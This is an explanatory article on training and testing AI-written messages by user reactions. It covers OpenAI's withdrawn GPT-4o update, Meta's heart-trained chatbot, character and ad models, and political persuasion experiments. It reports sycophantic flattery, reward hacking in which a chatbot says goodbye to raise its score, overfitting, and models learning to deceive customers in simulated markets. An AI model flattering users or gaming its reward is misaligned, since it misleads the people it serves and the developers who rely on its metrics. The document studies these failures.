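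Burtch and colleagues call divergent delivery intentional, and argue that advertisers want to know how each ad will perform when the platform targets it as usual. That defence is fair if the utility only wants to choose an ad for Facebook, but not if it also puts the winning message in its chatbot, where no algorithm will select a receptive audience. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance when both ads had identical settings for budget, bidding, placement and targeting, but only three tests in their sample qualified, and a search over two years found 17 more. Academics, like advertisers, have mistaken these tests for randomised experiments. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used the tools and found that most were wrongly presented that way.

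### Simulated customers

A utility that can't wait to test messages on 75,000 customers might have a language model simulate their responses. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, a paper from Spotify, compared this approach with data from Upworthy's readers. They took 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't, and had GPT-4o mini predict each headline's click-through rate ten times. Among real readers, the click-through rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for the questions. The averaged predictions were also lower for the questions, but by only 0.045 points, or 39% of the true effect.

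The researchers then used thousands of Upworthy's headlines to learn how the model's predictions relate to real clicks, and corrected the predictions accordingly. The two best methods recovered 62% and 68% of the effect, and the shortfall could be due to chance.

The correction assumes that the prediction captures everything about a change that affects people's reactions, and that the relationship between predictions and reactions is the same for the new change as for the old ones. Past tests can show that an assumption is false, but they can't show that it will hold for a new kind of change. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (August 2026) says that predictions can replace people "only by assumption, not by design". It also describes headlines as a near-ideal case, since they are short texts and the outcome is a click. GPT-4o mini is an old model and newer ones may predict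 better, but a company would still need real users to find out.

Years of tests on the chatbot's tone would therefore poorly predict how the utility's customers react when an answer leaves out a reason. A simulation of long-term trust would be even less reliable, because it would have to assume both that the model predicts customers' immediate reactions and that those reactions predict customers' later behavior. Spotify recommends using language models to weed out weak ideas before testing on people.

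### GPT-4o: a test winner that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that had done well in A/B tests. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too easily, which AI researchers call sycophancy, and OpenAI later withdrew the update.

The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* describes a broader reliance on users' preferences. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked people to choose between two responses, and GPT-4o's training drew on their choices. Early versions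 that relied heavily on such signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the release decision for the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates for the April update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those with some users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back every day. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure at OpenAI.

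Before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were concerned about the tone and said the model "felt" slightly off. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a channel on the company's Slack to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI gave more weight to two favourable metrics than to the testers' impression.

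The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Monday OpenAI was restoring the previous model, a version from late March that staff called GG.

But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. This points to a general weakness of testing one update after another. Each test compares a candidate with the current version, so if the current version already flatters people, the next can flatter them a little more and still look like a small change.

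People may well have liked HH, as the A/B test indicated, but the test couldn't show effects that OpenAI wasn't measuring. At the time, the company was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though these can't all be attributed to one update. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version doubled that share, a test with about 34,000 people per version would probably detect the increase if it were one of the metrics, but average satisfaction would hardly change.

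OpenAI published two explanations. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The second, on 2 May, promised changes to the release process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the A/B results look good.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
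- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process, and OpenAI improves its other evaluations and its A/B tests.
- Some users can volunteer to try a model before its release and comment on it directly.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

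OpenAI continued to use people's preferences in GPT-5, which includes a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower, more careful one. According to OpenAI's announcement, the router is continuously trained on signals that include how often users prefer a response, when they switch models, and measured correctness. *Sam Altman's Sprint* reports that engineers kept relying on user signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned about overusing them.

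Return visits remained a goal. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four people who had access to the company's Slack. A memo linked to his message set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure, saying that people return to ChatGPT when it is useful to them. That is often true, but HH also brought people back.

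In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. The company said 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, or about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026). Some of them protested that the newer models lacked its warmth, and one wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. They would count among GPT-4o's most satisfied users if satisfaction were measured by preferences and daily returns.

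## Training models on reactions: Meta's chatbots and advertisements

An A/B test compares existing versions. A developer who controls a model's weights can also use reactions to change the model that writes the messages. The developer trains a reward model on past reactions, then adjusts the message-writing model so that its messages get higher predicted scores. Meta has published detailed accounts of three projects in which it did this. It trained its assistant on heart emojis, made its AI characters more engaging, and trained an advertising tool on clicks.

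### From reactions to a reward model

Suppose the utility trains a reward model on old answers, each labelled by whether the customer pressed thumbs-up. The label depends on the question as well as the answer. Customers who ask how to submit a meter reading are probably happier than those who ask about the price rise, so the model could predict ratings fairly well from the topic alone.

Comparing two answers to the same question avoids this problem. The usual method relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each message a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people will prefer one message to the other:

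P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the situation, such as the customer's question, and a and b are two possible answers. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points makes it 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score has no natural zero.

To fit the scores, the developer collects pairs in which one message did better than the other, and trains the reward model to minimise the average of this loss:

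loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

The winning message is w and the losing one is l. The loss is 0.31 if the winner leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point, so training adjusts the model most on the pairs it ranks wrongly. If customers preferred version B to version A in 60% of comparisons, B's score would end up about 0.4 points higher than A's.

Most users see only one answer, however, so live products rarely produce pairs of answers to compare. Han and colleagues tested whether yes-or-no labels could replace them. They took a public set of paired answers from Anthropic, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This test was easier than real use because the random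 selection made every question equally likely to carry a good or a bad label, whereas in a live product the topic of a question often helps predict its label.

### Raising the score without drifting too far

Once the reward model can score any message, the developer trains the main model to write messages with high scores. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, give the objective they used for AdLlama, a model that suggests new wording for advertisements:

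maximise the average of r(x, y) − β KL(π, π_ref) − α length(y)

The average runs over the original advertisements, x, and the new versions, y, that the model writes for them.

- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the new version.
- KL(π, π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model in training, π, has moved from the model it started as, π_ref. To calculate it, the developer takes the messages that the new model writes, works out how many times likelier each has become, and averages the logarithms. If nothing has changed, the result is zero.
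- length(y) is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the new version. Meta added this term because training otherwise tended to make the advertisements too long.
- β and α are weights that the engineers choose. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, and a larger α keeps the text shorter.

The drift penalty is necessary because a reward model is reliable only for messages similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, training can produce strange text that scores well but that few readers would like. With the penalty, if one ignores the length term, each message's probability in the best possible outcome is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

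Suppose the utility's original chatbot gives version A 90% of the time and version B 10%, and that B leads by 0.4 points. B's share rises only to 14% if β is 1, but to about 86% if β is 0.1. Most of the utility's managers will never have seen the value of β, but when it is low, a mild preference held by 60 customers in 100 can determine what most customers hear.

### Training Meta AI on hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do so for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to return visits. When a user's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but it can't show that getting more hearts would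 make a chatbot bring more people back.

Because hearts are so rare, the researchers raised the share of loved replies in the training data to 10%. The resulting reward model scored a random loved reply above a random unloved one 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that A/B tests had measured.

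The team then used this reward model to train a version of Llama 3, Meta's language model. At each step Llama wrote four replies to a prompt, and training moved it towards the reply with the highest score, with a penalty for drift. Two other reward models, trained on paid annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. The weight on helpfulness stayed at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each of the three chatbots then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

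| | Weight on hearts: 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million replies. That result is secure, but the 9.7% is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts.

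Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as about 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better idea of the loss. If the scores are in its units, a gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply to that of the chatbot trained most heavily on hearts about 56% of the time. At the lower weight, the figure would be about 52%. By this measure, the loss was small for the moderate version but noticeable for the aggressive one.

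The goodbyes are an example of *reward hacking*, which means raising a score in a way that doesn't serve the score's purpose. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. Training on hearts therefore made the chatbot say goodbye more often, even when the user wasn't leaving. It answered one user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly.

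Han and colleagues saw visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But even the moderate version said goodbye nearly three times as often as the original, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. For the utility, the drop in questions could matter more than the extra goodbyes. A customer who asks why their bill went up may have a leaking pipe as well as a higher tariff, and a chatbot that has learned to end conversations cheerfully is less likely to ask about their usage.

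Apart from the farewells, the main change was that replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people had already been leaving most of them. Someone asking about a water bill has little reason to send a heart whether the answer is good or bad, so a utility that used hearts as a signal would learn mainly from its most talkative customers.

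The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style, and advised developers to combine it with separate checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety. Their own training used a reward for helpfulness and one for safety, but none specifically for accuracy. The model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

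When a developer adds the scores together, a gain in hearts can make up for a loss of helpfulness. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for replies that are already helpful enough. A goodbye would then earn credit at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

A later and longer project at Meta tried to make the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the chatbot, all built from Llama 3.1. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight came in the eight months after it. For each new version, the team gathered recent conversations, had annotators compare possible replies, updated the reward models and retrained the chatbot. The team then ran a seven-day A/B test of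 the new version against the one in use.

The tests measured *engagement breadth*, the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters. They also measured *engagement depth*, the total activity, such as messages sent, per user who engaged at all. The table shows each public version's results, along with its "win rate", the share of comparisons in which a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's. The team calculated win rates separately for conversations with the public and for internal ones, in which staff and contractors talked to the characters.

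| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

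Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures. By these figures, six were, because breadth fell slightly in version 8 and depth fell in version 12. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains on both. The record is still strong compared with the one-in-ten success rate that Kohavi and colleagues found for new ideas at several large companies.

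Some of the gains came from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 let users ask a character for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7%, and version 10 let characters send pictures unprompted. Depth counts only people who engaged, so a version that drove away casual users would raise the average even if nobody wrote more. This can't be the main reason for the gains in depth in versions 11, 13 and 14, because breadth rose too. A week is also too short to tell whether people will tire of a character's new manner.

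#### What went wrong in version 12

According to the reward model, version 12's replies won 70.7% of the comparisons on public conversations, the highest rate of any version, but depth fell by 2.9% with users. Nie and colleagues blame overfitting, saying that training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of replies that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores were unreliable. The win rate on internal conversations was only 43.7%, which was a warning sign of overfitting.

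The team now tries to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The evidence for that limit is thin, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on public conversations and were among the most successful. The 27-point gap between version 12's two win rates set it apart, which suggests that disagreement between reward models is a better warning sign than a high win rate, though one failure is not enough to be sure.

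Reward models also go out of date. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 did no better than chance at picking the preferred reply in live chats from November and December. In one A/B test, training the chatbot on prompts from conversations with its latest version produced 10.6% more depth than training it on older prompts. Both findings give a company a reason to collect conversations continuously and retrain often.

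#### Why users' reactions had only a supporting role

The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared two replies and chose the more engaging one. The team also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart, press thumbs-up, press thumbs-down or write a comment. Nie and colleagues concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning because chatbots could exploit several biases in them.

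Users often don't react to a clarifying question but press thumbs-up on the answer that follows. A model trained on those reactions therefore favours long answers over useful questions. Thumbs-up ratings also tend to come at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues connect this bias to the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update, and it also produced the goodbyes in Meta AI.

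The share of positive reactions also varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the use without judging the reply. The experiment on Anthropic's paired answers could not reveal this confusion of topic with quality. Finally, the models gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages.

The team therefore used only two of the signals, continuing and thumbs-up, and only to help choose examples. In this method, called rejection sampling, the chatbot or a larger sister model wrote several replies to a real prompt. The reward models ranked the replies, and the team added the best one to the training data if it scored high enough. This is less risky than training directly on the signal because the chatbot is trained to copy a limited set of good replies, not to keep raising its score.

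Users' behaviour still guided the project as a whole. The annotators judged how engaging a reply was, and the team used A/B tests to choose which methods to keep. For example, it switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm after the new one raised breadth by 1.5%. Using paid annotators may have protected the chatbot from the quirks of thumbs ratings, but their judgments were also used to make it more engaging.

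#### How the characters changed

Nie and colleagues report that the share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, the last version with a published figure. Nearly half of the rise had occurred by version 5 and more than half by version 7, all before the public launch, so public reactions can't have caused that part. Annotators who were asked for engaging replies seem to have favoured cheerful ones too.

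A style can also spread without being rewarded. In one experiment, the team removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A deployer that wants to remove a stylistic habit may therefore have to clean its conversation data as well as its reward model.

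Some changes clearly served users. On prompts from the public, the share of harmless requests that the chatbot wrongly refused fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15. Replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But version 7 did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 model on standard exams, scoring 50.5% against 68.0% on hard mathematics problems and 79.5% against 83.6% on a broad test of knowledge. Later versions made up the loss in general knowledge but not in mathematics.

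### AdLlama: advertisements trained on clicks

Businesses that advertise on Facebook can enter text and get other wordings from Meta's tool. They can edit or ignore the suggestions, and use up to five versions in an advertisement. The tool's first models learned to imitate examples that contractors or a larger language model had written by following instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". Jiang and colleagues created AdLlama by training an improved imitation model further on clicks.

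The clicks came from a feature that lets advertisers try out several texts of their own. The researchers found about seven million pairs in which only the main text differed, while the image, title and target audience were the same. They labelled the text with the higher click-through rate as the winner and attributed the difference in clicks to the wording. Some of the difference may have other causes, because the feature adjusts delivery while it compares the texts. Burtch and colleagues found that Meta's A/B tests showed different versions to different kinds of people, and the same may have happened here.

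Many of the labels must also have been due to chance. A text needed only 2,000 views to qualify. With that many views and a click-through rate of 3%, chance alone would typically put two equally good texts about half a percentage point apart. Training on seven million of these labels still produced a reward model that picked the more-clicked text in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The noise in the labels may be one reason the model wasn't more accurate.

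Even with penalties for drift and length, too much training made the text repetitive or irrelevant while the reward model's score kept rising. The researchers therefore chose a version of the model from earlier in training, with the help of a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data.

The A/B test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. A randomly chosen half had AdLlama in their tool, and the other half had the imitation model. The AdLlama group's click-through rate was 6.7% higher (p = 0.03), or roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so clicks probably increased, but by a very uncertain amount. Without adjustment for differences between the advertisers, such as their past click-through rates, the gap was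 about 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their texts, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the advertisers liked the suggestions more. But it also gave Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from that wider choice rather than from better writing.

Clicks are a proxy here too. Most advertisers want sales, but Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Someone may click on an advertisement because it describes the product well, or because it leaves out the price.

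### Titles, emails and search suggestions

Meta tested AdLlama only against another AI model, so the test can't show whether it writes better advertisements than people do. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, compared AI-written product titles with human-written ones on an Alibaba shopping platform. Titles from a language model given only a simple prompt got 9.8% fewer clicks than the human-written titles, while titles from a model of the same size trained on click data got 4.8% more. The company began using the method on all of the platform's traffic in late 2024, and clicks were 1.1% higher and advertising revenue per thousand views 1.0% higher than with human-written titles.

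This method, a form of direct preference optimisation, needs no separate reward model. In a single step, it makes the winning title more likely and the losing one less likely than they were under the starting model. Most products had few views, so the click data were noisy. An early attempt on 50,000 noisy pairs produced titles that beat the human ones only 42% of the time. Chen and colleagues then ran each comparison twice, side by side, and gave half weight to pairs in which the AI title did not win both times. They also gave more weight to bigger gains in clicks. The utility could also run its comparisons twice to find out how many of its winners won by chance.

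In July 2026, Lee, Samson and colleagues at Meta and the University of Michigan reported a cheaper approach that does not change the language model's weights. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, they trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on an advertiser's past A/B tests. A language model wrote five versions of a marketing message, the reward model ranked them, and the language model used the ranking to write five more. After many rounds of this and a human review, the team tested 40 AI-written versions of an email and ten human-written ones on 5.1 million recipients. A bandit algorithm gradually sent more of the emails in the versions that were performing best.

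The best AI version's open rate was 45.1% higher than the best human version's. Two smaller campaigns, a push notification and another email, showed gains of 46.7% and 36.2%. These gains are far larger than AdLlama's, but they compare the best of many AI versions with the best of a few human ones. The advantage came from writing many versions and selecting the one recipients opened most often. In the main test, only 22 of the 50 versions beat the average human email, so at least 19 of the 40 AI versions did not.

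The reward model ranked the winner 19th, and its top-ranked candidate finished 43rd out of 50. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a model should narrow down the candidates and that real users should make the final choice. For the utility, this would mean that even a well-trained reward model might not identify the answer its customers like best, and whether that answer is complete is a separate question. Lee and colleagues measured engagement such as opens and did not report purchases.

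Some companies retrain their models every day. *AIGQ* (2026) describes one such system, which suggests search terms on the home page of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and is trained by reinforcement learning with clicks as the reward. In a 30-day A/B test, the system increased orders by 10.3% and the share of users who returned within a week by 3.7%. In a separate ten-day test, the daily updates themselves raised click-through rates.

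### Whether anyone was better informed

None of Meta's three projects measured whether people knew more, or believed fewer false things, after reading what the model wrote. Researchers came closest in the heart experiment, where they found that the reward model was bad at recognising facts, but they didn't check whether the heart-trained chatbots made more false statements to users. Annotators' helpfulness scores may partly reflect accuracy, but they can't show what a user believed after reading a reply, or whether the missing follow-up question would have changed that.

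The exams in the work on AI characters tested the model, not the people talking to it. A character could retain its knowledge but use less of it in conversation because users enjoy something else more. People who chat with a character for fun may not want to learn anything, so this gap matters less than it would at a utility. Nie and colleagues also didn't report whether spending more time with the characters made users feel better or worse.

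The omission is more serious for AdLlama, because people act on the claims in advertisements. Jiang and colleagues did not report how accurate the new texts were, or whether people who clicked bought the product and were glad they had. They list creativity, obedience to the advertiser's instructions and a varied mix of advertisements for future work, but not accuracy. Advertisers had to approve each text, and they know their own products, but they also profit from the clicks. In simulated markets, models trained to win customers have learned to deceive them.

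Keeping advertisements accurate might reduce conversions, such as purchases after a click, and a system at the Chinese search company Baidu gives some idea of how much. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write search advertisements, adding its rewards one at a time. With rewards only for length and format, the text scored 0.881 for quality, a measure that combines correctness, relevance and avoiding risky claims. Adding a reward for predicted conversions raised the predicted rate from 0.128% to 0.450% but lowered the quality score to 0.658. The text also became much more repetitive.

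The team then added a penalty for stock phrases, which lowered predicted conversions to 0.320%, and a reward for quality, which lowered them to 0.184% and raised the quality score to 0.935. A more precise way of assigning credit to individual words raised predicted conversions slightly, to a final 0.203%. The finished model therefore kept less than a quarter of the gain it could make when nothing rewarded accuracy. Some of the lost gain may never have been real, because the conversion figures are predictions by a model that the training could have been exploiting. With real users, the finished system still achieved 9.2% more conversions than Baidu's older model, and 94% of its advertisements passed the company's compliance checks, up from 73%.

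In Wang and colleagues' examples, the older advertisements tended to answer a search with general information, and the new ones worked a sales message into the answer. The quality reward penalises factual errors and misleading or exaggerated claims but has no penalty for leaving out a relevant fact, so the utility's version B could score as well as version A.

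## Message testing in political campaigns

Political campaigns also choose messages by how people react, and researchers have measured the results more directly than Meta did in its three projects. In a survey experiment, people watch an advertisement or talk to a chatbot and then state their opinion, so the experiment measures changes in opinion instead of clicks or hearts. An opinion in a survey is still only a proxy for a vote, and the difference between the two is large.

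### How far one advertisement moves people

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) describes experiments run in 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential race, between March and Election Day. In each of those weeks, 1,000 or 2,000 Americans watched one or two campaign advertisements, or one for car insurance, then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. Across 59 experiments, 49 advertisements and 34,000 people, the average advertisement moved ratings of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

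Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect hid large opposing effects, as it could if an advertisement won over some voters and repelled others. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. The measured effects varied between advertisements no more than chance would produce. If journals had published only the statistically significant effects on candidates' ratings, readers would have seen four striking results, and theorists might have invented explanations for them.

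Experiments with 1,000 people can easily miss modest differences between advertisements. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments that 51 campaigns, all on the Democratic side, ran in 2018 and 2020 through the testing company Swayable. More than 500,000 people took part in total, and each watched either one of 617 advertisements or a public service announcement. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but the dataset includes every experiment that met the study's criteria, so neither the company nor its clients could leave out failures.

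| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The last column excludes the differences that chance alone would produce. The two studies are compatible, because the presidential average is close to the 2016 figure and the 2016 experiments could not have detected a standard deviation as small as 0.3 points. The differences between advertisements are small in absolute terms, but an advertisement one standard deviation above the average was typically about 50% more persuasive.

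Campaigns would not need to test advertisements if they could recognise the better ones in advance. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code each advertisement for traits that consultants and academics consider important, such as its tone, its use of facts, the emotions it appealed to and who was speaking. They then made 39 checks of whether a trait predicted persuasiveness. Only one showed a significant effect in the same direction in every set of elections it covered. Pushier advertisements did more for a candidate's ratings but did not consistently win more votes. Negative words dependably helped Upworthy's headlines, but almost no trait was that dependable in the political archive, which is a good argument for testing each new advertisement.

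### What a campaign gains by testing first

The winner's curse applies here too, since part of the top advertisement's lead is luck. If the true effects and the errors both follow a bell curve, the part that is real is, on average:

true lead = measured lead × τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Suppose a campaign tests five advertisements with an average effect of 1 point. The standard deviation of their true effects (τ) and the typical error in measuring one of them (s) are both 0.5 points. The top scorer will appear to have an effect of about 1.8 points, but only half of its lead over the average advertisement is real, so its true effect will be about 1.4 points. The campaign overestimates the winner's effect, but that effect is still about 40% larger than the average advertisement's.

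Hewitt and colleagues simulated how many votes a campaign could gain by testing its advertisements. They assumed that each advertisement costs $15,000 to produce, that surveying each person costs $2.50, and that a campaign that doesn't test spends $200 on advertising for each vote it gains, an estimate from earlier research. On these assumptions, a campaign should spend roughly 10% to 13% of its media budget on testing. With $1 million, for instance, it could make five advertisements for $75,000 and survey 18,000 people for $45,000.

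| Media budget | Votes gained without testing | Extra votes from testing | Cost per vote with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | about $152 |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | about $124 |

A campaign with five times the budget gains nearly ten times as many extra votes from testing, because it can afford to test more advertisements on more people and show the winner to a larger audience. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections. Testing has also become more common. Swayable tested advertisements for Democratic candidates in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and in 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* claims that the company tested advertisements for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025.

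The simulated votes depend on how survey results translate to real elections. Survey participants watch the whole advertisement and answer questions immediately, while people at home may leave the room and vote weeks later. For the 2020 races below the presidency, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that effects in the field were only about a hundredth as large as in surveys (0.015 points compared with 1.51, a figure from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*). The $200 price per vote already accounts for this. But the simulation also assumes that every advertisement's effect shrinks by the same proportion, so that the most effective advertisement in the survey is also the most effective in the election. Hewitt and colleagues know of no study that has tested this.

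Actual votes are harder to study because ballots are secret. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) therefore randomly chose where a set of digital advertisements would run and compared the Democratic vote share between precincts. The advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times and had a very small effect.

### From advertisements to conversations

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments on what makes such a chatbot persuasive. The experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and, according to the preprint, included 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers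 instructed the model to argue for one side of one of 707 issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, though participants could leave after two turns with full pay.

The conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This isn't directly comparable to the 0.8 points for a presidential advertisement, because people hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on most policies. A fairer comparison is with participants who only read a 200-word argument by the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the written argument with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

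Not every study has found an advantage for conversation. In two studies on controversial issues in the United States, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the recipient were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate for conversation probably deserves more weight, at least for Britain, because their sample was much larger than those of earlier studies of the question.

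They also compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| What the researchers changed | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
| A reward model that picks each reply, with open models | 2.3 points |
| The same, with models from commercial labs | 0.6 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 points |
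| Information about the person | 0.4 points |

The reward model worked much like the one that chose BlenderBot's replies, but it predicted changes in opinion instead of users' next messages. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on about 56,000 persuasive conversations and had it choose from at least 12 drafts at each turn. With the reward model, a model small enough to run on a laptop shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect.

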